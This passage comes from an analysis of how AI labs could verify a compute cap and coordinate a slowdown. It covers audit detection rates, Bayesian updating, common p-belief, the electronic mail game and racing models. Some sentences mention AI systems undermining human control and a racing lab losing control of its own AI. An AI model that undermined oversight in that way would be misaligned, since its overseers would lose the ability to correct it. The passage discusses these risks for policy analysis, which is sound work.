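Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a much stronger reason to misreport. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. When they introduced the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, they wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" of it (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

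A 6% error matters more for a larger company. If it means 6% of all the company's computing, then for Lab A's 100,000 chips it amounts to 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations in half a year, which is below the threshold for declaring a run. For a company with a million such chips, it is 4.7 × 10²⁶, almost as much as Lab A's entire declared training run. So even if a 6% error is small enough to reassure Lab A's rivals, Lab A could still worry about a larger competitor.

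### Whether there is anything clear enough to verify

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verification is premature. She writes that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible.

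She says one benefit is that this "creates common knowledge between companies". She means that companies need to understand one another's safety work well enough to try it themselves, and that they mostly learn about it from what rivals publish because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult.

Her objection is strong against a registry entry such as "Lab A has adequate safeguards", but weaker against "Lab A used 278 million chip-hours on this training run", which is a claim about machines and time. This is a good reason to start with compute. Lifland adds that nearly every plan for slowing down AI development needs some check on compute, even a plan that is mainly about safeguards, since a company could otherwise use unmonitored computers to get around the rules.

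Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes in laws that depend on those counts. Dean and Larsen face a similar problem with their two classes of research, and admit that "capabilities" is hard to define crisply. The founders of a registry would need to settle such definitions before the first audit. Otherwise, a lab and its auditor could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the lab had broken a rule.

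Because compute is only a proxy for danger, companies might also agree on a measure closer to what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, to coordinate a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*).

### What one clean report is worth

Suppose Lab B thinks there is a 90% chance that Lab A is compliant. An auditor then examines Lab A and finds nothing wrong. Assume the auditor catches a violation 60% of the time, as in the hidden data center example, and never raises a false alarm.

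Imagine 1,000 labs in Lab A's position. On Lab B's estimate, 900 are compliant and all of them get clean reports. The other 100 are not, and the auditor catches 60 of them and misses 40. That makes 940 clean reports, of which 900 are for compliant labs, so Lab B should now be about 95.7% confident in Lab A. In general, if $p$ is the probability of compliance before the audit and $d$ is the chance of detecting a violation, the probability after a clean report is

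$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

If the auditor would catch 90% of violations, there are only ten misses among 910 clean reports, and the probability rises to 98.9%.

| Confidence before the audit | After a clean report, 60% detection | After a clean report, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

All the inputs are guesses. The 90% is Lab B's opinion of Lab A, and Lab C might start from 50%, so the two labs could have common knowledge of the same clean report and still differ widely afterwards. The detection rate is also a guess, because nobody has a record of past violations from which to estimate it. Tests such as Kimpson's measure how well a sensor works on a chip that the auditor can reach, but not how often a lab would have chips elsewhere.

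Further clean reports on the same period raise Lab B's confidence only if each audit could catch a violation that earlier ones missed. If each audit had an independent 60% chance of catching the same violation, three clean reports would raise Lab B's confidence from 90% to 99.3%. But the 60% may instead mean that the auditor always finds a secret run in the places it visits, and that 40% of secret runs take place somewhere it never goes. In that case, the first clean report raises Lab B's confidence to 95.7%, and the second and third add nothing unless the auditor looks somewhere new.

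The assumption of no false alarms matters little as long as the report is clean. If the auditor wrongly accused 10% of compliant labs, a clean report would still leave Lab B 95.3% confident. An accusation would be much harder to interpret, because the auditor would accuse 90 compliant labs and 60 violators out of the 1,000. If Lab B dropped the cap at the first accusation, it would usually be reacting to a mistake. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, beginning with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. If doubts remained, the verifier could demand more intrusive checks, then a temporary halt to the data center in question or partial penalties.

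## How much shared confidence mutual restraint needs

A clean report from an auditor who catches 60% of violations raises Lab B's confidence that Lab A is complying from 90% to 95.7%. Lab B then has to decide whether to stay under the cap for another half-year. It has four rivals besides Lab A, and each is making the same decision while uncertain about Lab B.

Suppose holding back is worth 1 to a lab if every rival does the same, and −M if any rival races. A lab that races gets 0 whatever the others do. These payoffs fit companies that mean it when they say they would slow down if the others did. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, use the same ones for the two generals. If $p$ is Lab B's probability that all its rivals will hold back, then holding back is worth $p-(1-p)M$ on average. This is at least zero when

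$$p \ge \frac{M}{1+M}.$$

If being left behind is four times as bad as joint restraint is good, Lab B has to be 80% sure that its rivals will hold back before it does the same, and 90% sure if being left behind is nine times as bad. Nobody has measured this ratio for a real AI company.

### Common p-belief

Lab B's rivals will hold back only if they are confident too, so Lab B has to consider what they believe about one another. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) developed the standard tool for this. A lab *p-believes* a fact if it gives the fact a probability of at least $p$. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

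Nobody has to check the levels one by one. Call an event *p-evident* if, whenever it is true, everyone gives it a probability of at least $p$. Monderer and Samet proved that a fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event is true and guarantees that everyone p-believes the fact. The event covers every level because, whenever it happens, everyone thinks it has probably happened, and so thinks that everyone else probably thinks so, and so on. With $p=1$, common p-belief is essentially ordinary common knowledge. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, prove the theorem for any finite group, including groups whose members can each receive a continuous range of signals.

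### Six audited labs

Suppose six labs belong to the registry. Before the audits, each lab knows whether it is compliant itself and thinks each rival has a 90% chance of being compliant. Auditors examine all six labs, catch a violation 60% of the time, never raise a false alarm, and publish every report in the registry.

Let $Q$ be the event "all six labs comply and all six reports are clean". When $Q$ is true, Lab B knows that it has complied and sees five clean reports on its rivals. If the labs' decisions to cheat are independent, and so are the auditors' mistakes, Lab B's probability for $Q$ is

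$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.94}\right)^5 \approx 0.957^5 \approx 0.805,$$

where the last figure uses the unrounded fraction. The other five labs can do the same sum about their own rivals. $Q$ is therefore p-evident with $p \approx 0.805$, and when all six labs comply, they have common p-belief at that level that they all comply.

None of the labs knows that $Q$ is common p-belief among them. If Lab A had cheated without being detected, the other five would see the same six clean reports and would still be 80.5% confident in $Q$. But Lab A would give $Q$ a probability of zero, so $Q$ would not be common p-belief for any positive $p$.

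With M = 4, the labs are just above the threshold of 0.8. Suppose that every compliant lab plans to hold back if it sees six clean reports, and that a lab that complied in the first half of the year will follow this plan in the second. Holding back is then worth about 0.02 to Lab B, compared with 0 for racing. With M = 9, holding back is worth about −0.95, so Lab B races.

| Chance that an audit catches a violation | Confidence in all five rivals | Largest M at which labs can hold back |
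|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0.590 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.805 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 0.946 | 17.6 |

Clearing the threshold makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If every lab expects the others to race, racing is still each lab's best response, however good the audits are.

The independence assumption matters most for the auditors. Suppose they all use one method, which has a 60% chance of working everywhere and a 40% chance of working nowhere. Each audit still catches a violation 60% of the time, but five clean reports now leave Lab B only 78.3% confident, which is too low for M = 4. Shared competitive pressure instead raises a compliant lab's confidence. If labs tend to cheat or comply together, a lab that has complied has some reason to think that the others have too.

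The group's $p$ is the confidence of its least confident member. If Lab C initially gave each rival only an 80% chance of complying, it would be 62% confident after the same five reports and would race. If the others knew this, they would race too, even though none of them had learned anything bad about anyone's conduct.

### A seventh lab

Now suppose Lab G joins the registry but does not let auditors in. The other labs give it the same 90% chance of complying that they gave one another before the audits. Lab B's confidence that all its rivals comply falls to 0.805 × 0.9, or about 0.724, and restraint at M = 4 fails. To restore restraint without auditing Lab G, the auditors would have to catch about 79% of violations at the other six labs.

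Auditing Lab G would help but would not be enough. With seven audited labs and 60% detection, each lab's confidence in all six of its rivals is 0.770. At this detection rate, the largest group that can hold back when M is 4 is therefore six labs.

These figures assume that one racing lab does as much harm as several. If Lab G is small and years behind, its racing might do the others little harm, and they could reasonably leave it out of the calculation. An unaudited lab at the frontier is a more serious concern, especially if it belongs to a country that refuses inspectors.

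### Why each belief has to be about everyone at once

One way to check the labs' confidence is to ask a chain of separate questions, such as whether A thinks the agreement is holding, whether B thinks that A thinks so, and so on. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, calls a fact *iterated p-belief* if every such chain holds with probability at least $p$ at each link. Iterated p-belief is the same as common knowledge when $p = 1$, but it can be much weaker than common p-belief when $p < 1$.

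Morris gives an example with two people and six equally likely situations, which we can apply to Labs A and B with $p = 0.6$:

| Situation | Is the agreement holding? | Lab A cannot rule out | Lab B cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | yes | 1, 2 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 3 | yes | 3 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 4 | no | 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 5 | no | 5, 6 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 6 | no | 5, 6 | 2, 5, 6 |

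In situation 3, Lab B gives a probability of two-thirds to "A believes that the agreement is holding", which is true in situations 1 and 3. It also gives two-thirds to "A believes that B believes it", which is true in situations 3 and 4. Every longer chain works out the same way, so the fact is iterated 0.6-belief. But both statements are true only in situation 3, and Lab B gives that situation a probability of one-third. Common p-belief fails here because it requires Lab B to be confident that all the statements are true together.

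Iterated p-belief and common p-belief can differ enormously. For any $p$ below 1, Morris constructs a case in which a fact is almost always iterated p-belief but is never common p-belief, even at a level barely above one-half. These cases can be very contrived, and his construction for 0.999 against 0.501 uses about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ situations. Still, an equilibrium depends on common p-belief. Iterated p-belief instead describes what happens when players keep revising their plans in response to what the others did last time.

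### How far labs can disagree

Common p-belief also limits how far apart the labs' opinions can be. If two labs start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some fact are common p-belief, those current probabilities differ by at most $1-p$. Neeman (1996) proved this in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, improving on Monderer and Samet's limit of $2(1-p)$.

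Neeman's limit cannot be tightened. In an example with $p = 0.8$, three situations have probabilities 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and Lab C has complied in the first two. Lab A can tell only whether the third situation has occurred, and Lab B only whether the first has. In the middle situation, Lab A is certain that Lab C has complied, and Lab B is 80% sure. Each lab gives the middle situation a probability of 0.8, so their opinions are common 0.8-belief, yet those opinions differ by exactly 0.2.

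At the six labs' level of 0.805, the limit is about 0.195. In the audit example, two labs that started at 90% and 50% ended up at 95.7% and 71.4% after the same clean report. That difference of 0.243 exceeds the limit, so if their opinions were common p-belief at 0.805, the labs could not have reached them by updating from a common prior. More audit reports like this one might slowly narrow the gap, but the labs would do better to find out why one of them was so suspicious at first.

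### Why labs should not wait for confirmations

The six-lab calculation assumes that every lab sees every report. If each rival instead has an independent 2% chance of having missed the reports, and would race without them, Lab B's confidence falls from 0.805 to 0.727 and restraint at M = 4 fails. Having the labs confirm receipt to one another as a precaution can make the problem far worse.

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed why. Suppose Labs A and B want to hold back together, but only if Lab X, a developer outside the registry, has stopped training. They think there is a 95% chance that it has. An inspector tells only Lab A whether Lab X has stopped. If it has, Lab A's computer emails Lab B's, and each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives until one gets lost. Each message has a chance ε of getting lost, which we set at 1%.

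If Lab B hears nothing, the likeliest explanation is that Lab X is still training, so Lab B races. Now suppose Lab A has sent its first message and received no confirmation. Either the message was lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. Lab A's probability that Lab B never heard is therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2-\varepsilon} \approx 0.5025.$$

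Lab A is less than 50% confident that Lab B will hold back, and it needs 80%, so it races.

Suppose Lab B has received and confirmed the first message but heard nothing more. By the same calculation, its confirmation was slightly more likely than not to have been lost. If it was lost, Lab A is in the position just described and will race, so Lab B races too. The same argument applies to every later message. Even if 40 messages get through, both labs race, although each knows that Lab X has stopped, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels.

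The labs can hold back if Lab A sends a single, unconfirmed message. Lab A is 99% sure that Lab B has heard, and Lab B, having heard, is certain. Morris and Shin show that restraint is possible this way whenever ε, the chance that the message is lost, is below $1/(M+1)$, or 20% for M = 4. The single message gives the labs common 0.99-belief that Lab X has stopped, while the chain of confirmations never gives them common p-belief for any $p$ of one-half or more. As Morris points out, better information can therefore reduce common p-belief.

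*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can then choose the riskier, more rewarding action. A registry can act as the mediator by publishing all six audit reports to all six labs at once. The labs should base their restraint on that publication, without requiring receipts from one another.

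Larger groups may be less fragile. De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, finds that with more than two players, extra confirmations need not hurt. The players can settle on a plan that requires only a few of the confirmations, though they would all have to settle on the same plan.

Uncertain delivery times cause a similar problem even if every message arrives. In the earlier example of an undated entry, Lab A cancels its training run when it posts the news, and Lab B cancels when the entry arrives, one or two hours later. This works if both labs follow the plan. Suppose instead that each lab chooses when to stop, cannot see when the other stops, and loses M for every hour it has stopped alone but gains 1 for every hour that both have stopped. If Lab B plans to stop $y$ hours after the entry arrives, Lab A will wait until $y+2$ hours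 after posting, when it can be sure that Lab B has stopped. Likewise, if Lab A plans to stop $x$ hours after posting, Lab B will wait until $x-1$ hours after the entry arrives. Both plans can be best replies only if $x = (x-1)+2$, which is impossible, so neither lab ever stops. Morris and Shin give this argument for M above 1 and two equally likely delivery times. The labs can avoid the problem by setting a stopping date on a shared clock.

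### Labs that follow orders and labs that follow their interests

Morris and Shin point out that even the long chain of confirmations would do no harm if both generals could be relied on to follow orders, as computers can. General A would have orders to attack whenever the enemy was unprepared, and General B to attack if he had received at least one message. They would nearly always succeed, without common p-belief. The plan fails only when each general, like a company, decides for himself after seeing which messages have arrived, and would rather the other general attacked alone than do so himself.

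*Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) gives an example of good orders that can look strange to the agent following them. Alice sends Bob two copies of a message, each with a 10% chance of getting lost. Bob acts if he receives at least one, and replies to tell her whether he did. Alice acts regardless of his reply. Bob acts too 99% of the time, but in 0.9% of cases Alice receives a "no" from him and still acts, certain that she is alone. A processor will do this if its program requires it, but a lab that expected to lose M would not.

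Zamir and Moses prove that an agent's average confidence when it acts equals the probability that the action succeeds, under a condition that holds in most practical cases. If the action succeeds with probability $1-\varepsilon^2$, then the agent is at least $1-\varepsilon$ confident of success in at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases in which it acts. For example, for everyone to hold back in 99% of the cases in which Lab A does, Lab A must be at least 90% confident that everyone is holding back in at least 90% of those cases.

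The average can hide how rarely a lab is confident enough to hold back. In one of their constructions, with numbers chosen to fit our threshold, Lab A's rivals hold back 80% of the time. In 5% of cases, Lab A receives proof that they are holding back. In the other 95%, it is only 78.9% confident that they are. If Lab A follows orders, it holds back every time, and 80% of those attempts succeed. If it follows its interests and M is 4, it holds back only in the 5% of cases with proof.

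A lab could make itself more like an order-following processor by committing in advance, for instance with hardware that stops a training run when a certain entry appears in the registry. It would also help if the labs' interests were closer. Suppose that if one of two labs races, both lose M, perhaps because they expect the racer's AI to cause a disaster. Each lab then needs only $M/(2M+1)$ confidence in the other, which is about 44% for M = 4. Morris and Shin show that because this is below one-half, restraint can remain an equilibrium under any system of messages, including the chain of confirmations. With M = 4, if the conditions for restraint are 99% likely, there is an equilibrium in which the labs hold back at least 95% of the time.

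### Choosing the cap itself

Agreeing on the level of a cap is harder than the two-way choice considered so far, because there are infinitely many possible levels. Morris and Shin give the example of two retired generals who want to meet somewhere along a street, ideally at one end in dry weather and at the other in wet weather. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is very occasionally wrong. However accurate the forecast, the only workable plan is to ignore the weather and always meet at the same spot.

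The same thing could happen to a cap meant to adjust to the level of danger. Suppose danger is equally likely to be high or low. Lab A knows which it is, and Lab B has a reading that is wrong 5% of the time. They intend to cap their training runs at 4 × 10²⁶ operations when danger is high and 6 × 10²⁶ when it is low, but each mainly wants to match the other. When Lab B's reading is high, there is a 5% chance that Lab A is using the higher cap, so Lab B hedges and chooses 4.1 × 10²⁶. When its reading is low, it chooses 5.9 × 10²⁶. Lab A responds by moving its caps to 4.19 × 10²⁶ and 5.81 × 10²⁶. Each response shrinks the difference between the high-danger and low-danger caps by another 10%, until both labs use 5 × 10²⁶ whatever the danger.

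According to Morris and Shin, when people choose from a continuous range, a convention can depend only on facts that are common knowledge whenever they hold. The labs could therefore write a fixed number into the agreement, or tie the cap to something the registry publishes on a stated date. They could also permit only a short list of caps. If 4 and 6 were the only options, Lab B could not hedge, and its best choice would be to match its reading.

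### When racing pays even if the others hold back

All these calculations assume that a lab prefers to show restraint if it trusts its rivals to do the same. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a harsher contest between economies, in which each side's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, because a side becomes less secure if it pauses while its opponent races, and racing still increases its lead if its opponent pauses.

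To include this temptation, suppose that racing while everyone else holds back is worth $1+T$ instead of 0. If T is positive, a lab races even when $p = 1$. A penalty could change its mind. If a racing lab has a chance $d$ of getting caught and then loses L, holding back is the better choice when

$$dL \ge pT + (1-p)M.$$

With T = 1, M = 4 and 60% detection, the penalty has to be at least 1.7 times the value of joint restraint if the labs fully trust one another, and at least 2.6 times that value at the six labs' confidence of 0.805. Greater shared confidence reduces the penalty that an agreement needs, but even full confidence does not remove the need for a penalty here.

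Without an authority that can impose penalties, the labs can threaten to resume racing. Suppose they decide again every half-year, and race for good once they catch anyone cheating. Let $w$ be the weight that a lab gives to the next half-year compared with this one. A lab that cheats gains T now and has a chance $d$ of losing all the future benefits of restraint, which are worth $w/(1-w)$. If it is sure that the others will hold back until they catch someone, it will comply when

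$$\frac{d\,w}{1-w} \ge T, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w \ge \frac{T}{T+d}.$$

With T = 1, $w$ has to be at least 0.625 if the detection rate is 60%, and at least 0.91 if it is 10%. A company that values next year's profits would easily meet the first condition. But $w$ also reflects the chance that there will still be a contest in six months, so a lab that expects one secret training run to put it permanently ahead has little to fear from its rivals racing afterwards.

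Some authors doubt that the temptation is so strong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a racer is less likely to gain a decisive advantage than people often suppose. For example, the racer might lose control of its own AI, or a rival might steal the model. The paper concludes that the expected benefit of racing against an opponent who holds back is modestly lower than advocates of racing think, and that this is enough to mean racing is not always the best choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

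*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two profit-seeking firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies is a race. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing, which roughly means letting safety research keep up, is. At intermediate risk, both are possible, so what the firms expect of each other matters.

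We can work out from the model's formulas when two equally advanced firms would both be better off pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. Suppose that racing would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year, and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing is then better for both if the risk from racing is equivalent to a constant 10% a year or more. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so the result does not depend on goodwill.

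Monitoring still matters when firms see each other's internal capabilities only after a lag, as they do in an extension. A longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain, because a cheating firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and finds that imperfect monitoring turns the contest into a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give in first. Prompt declarations and audits would shorten the lag, as long as auditors could detect the secret work.

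### When more information makes a race more dangerous

A well-known earlier model suggests the opposite. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can speed up by skimping on safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

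Their formulas give these results for six teams with μ = 6 and an enmity of 1:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 14% |
| Everyone's capability | 38% |

When teams know everyone's capability, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take large risks, and they seldom win. This makes public information more dangerous, though the order can reverse if enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public information and 78% when each team knows only its own capability. Complete ignorance is still the safest, at 50%.

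This is a concern for a registry, because a declaration of 5 × 10²⁶ operations lets rivals estimate how close they are. But the teams in the model choose their safety levels once and have no agreement to monitor. As *Racing to Ruin* notes, questions of observability and of coordination over time therefore do not arise. Armstrong and his coauthors also acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach, and they suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium.

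A registry can partly separate information about compliance, which restraint depends on, from information about capability, which is the dangerous kind in their model. If an auditor confirmed the compute figure in a lab's sealed declaration, the zero-knowledge proof described earlier would show rivals that the lab had kept to the cap without revealing how close behind them it was.
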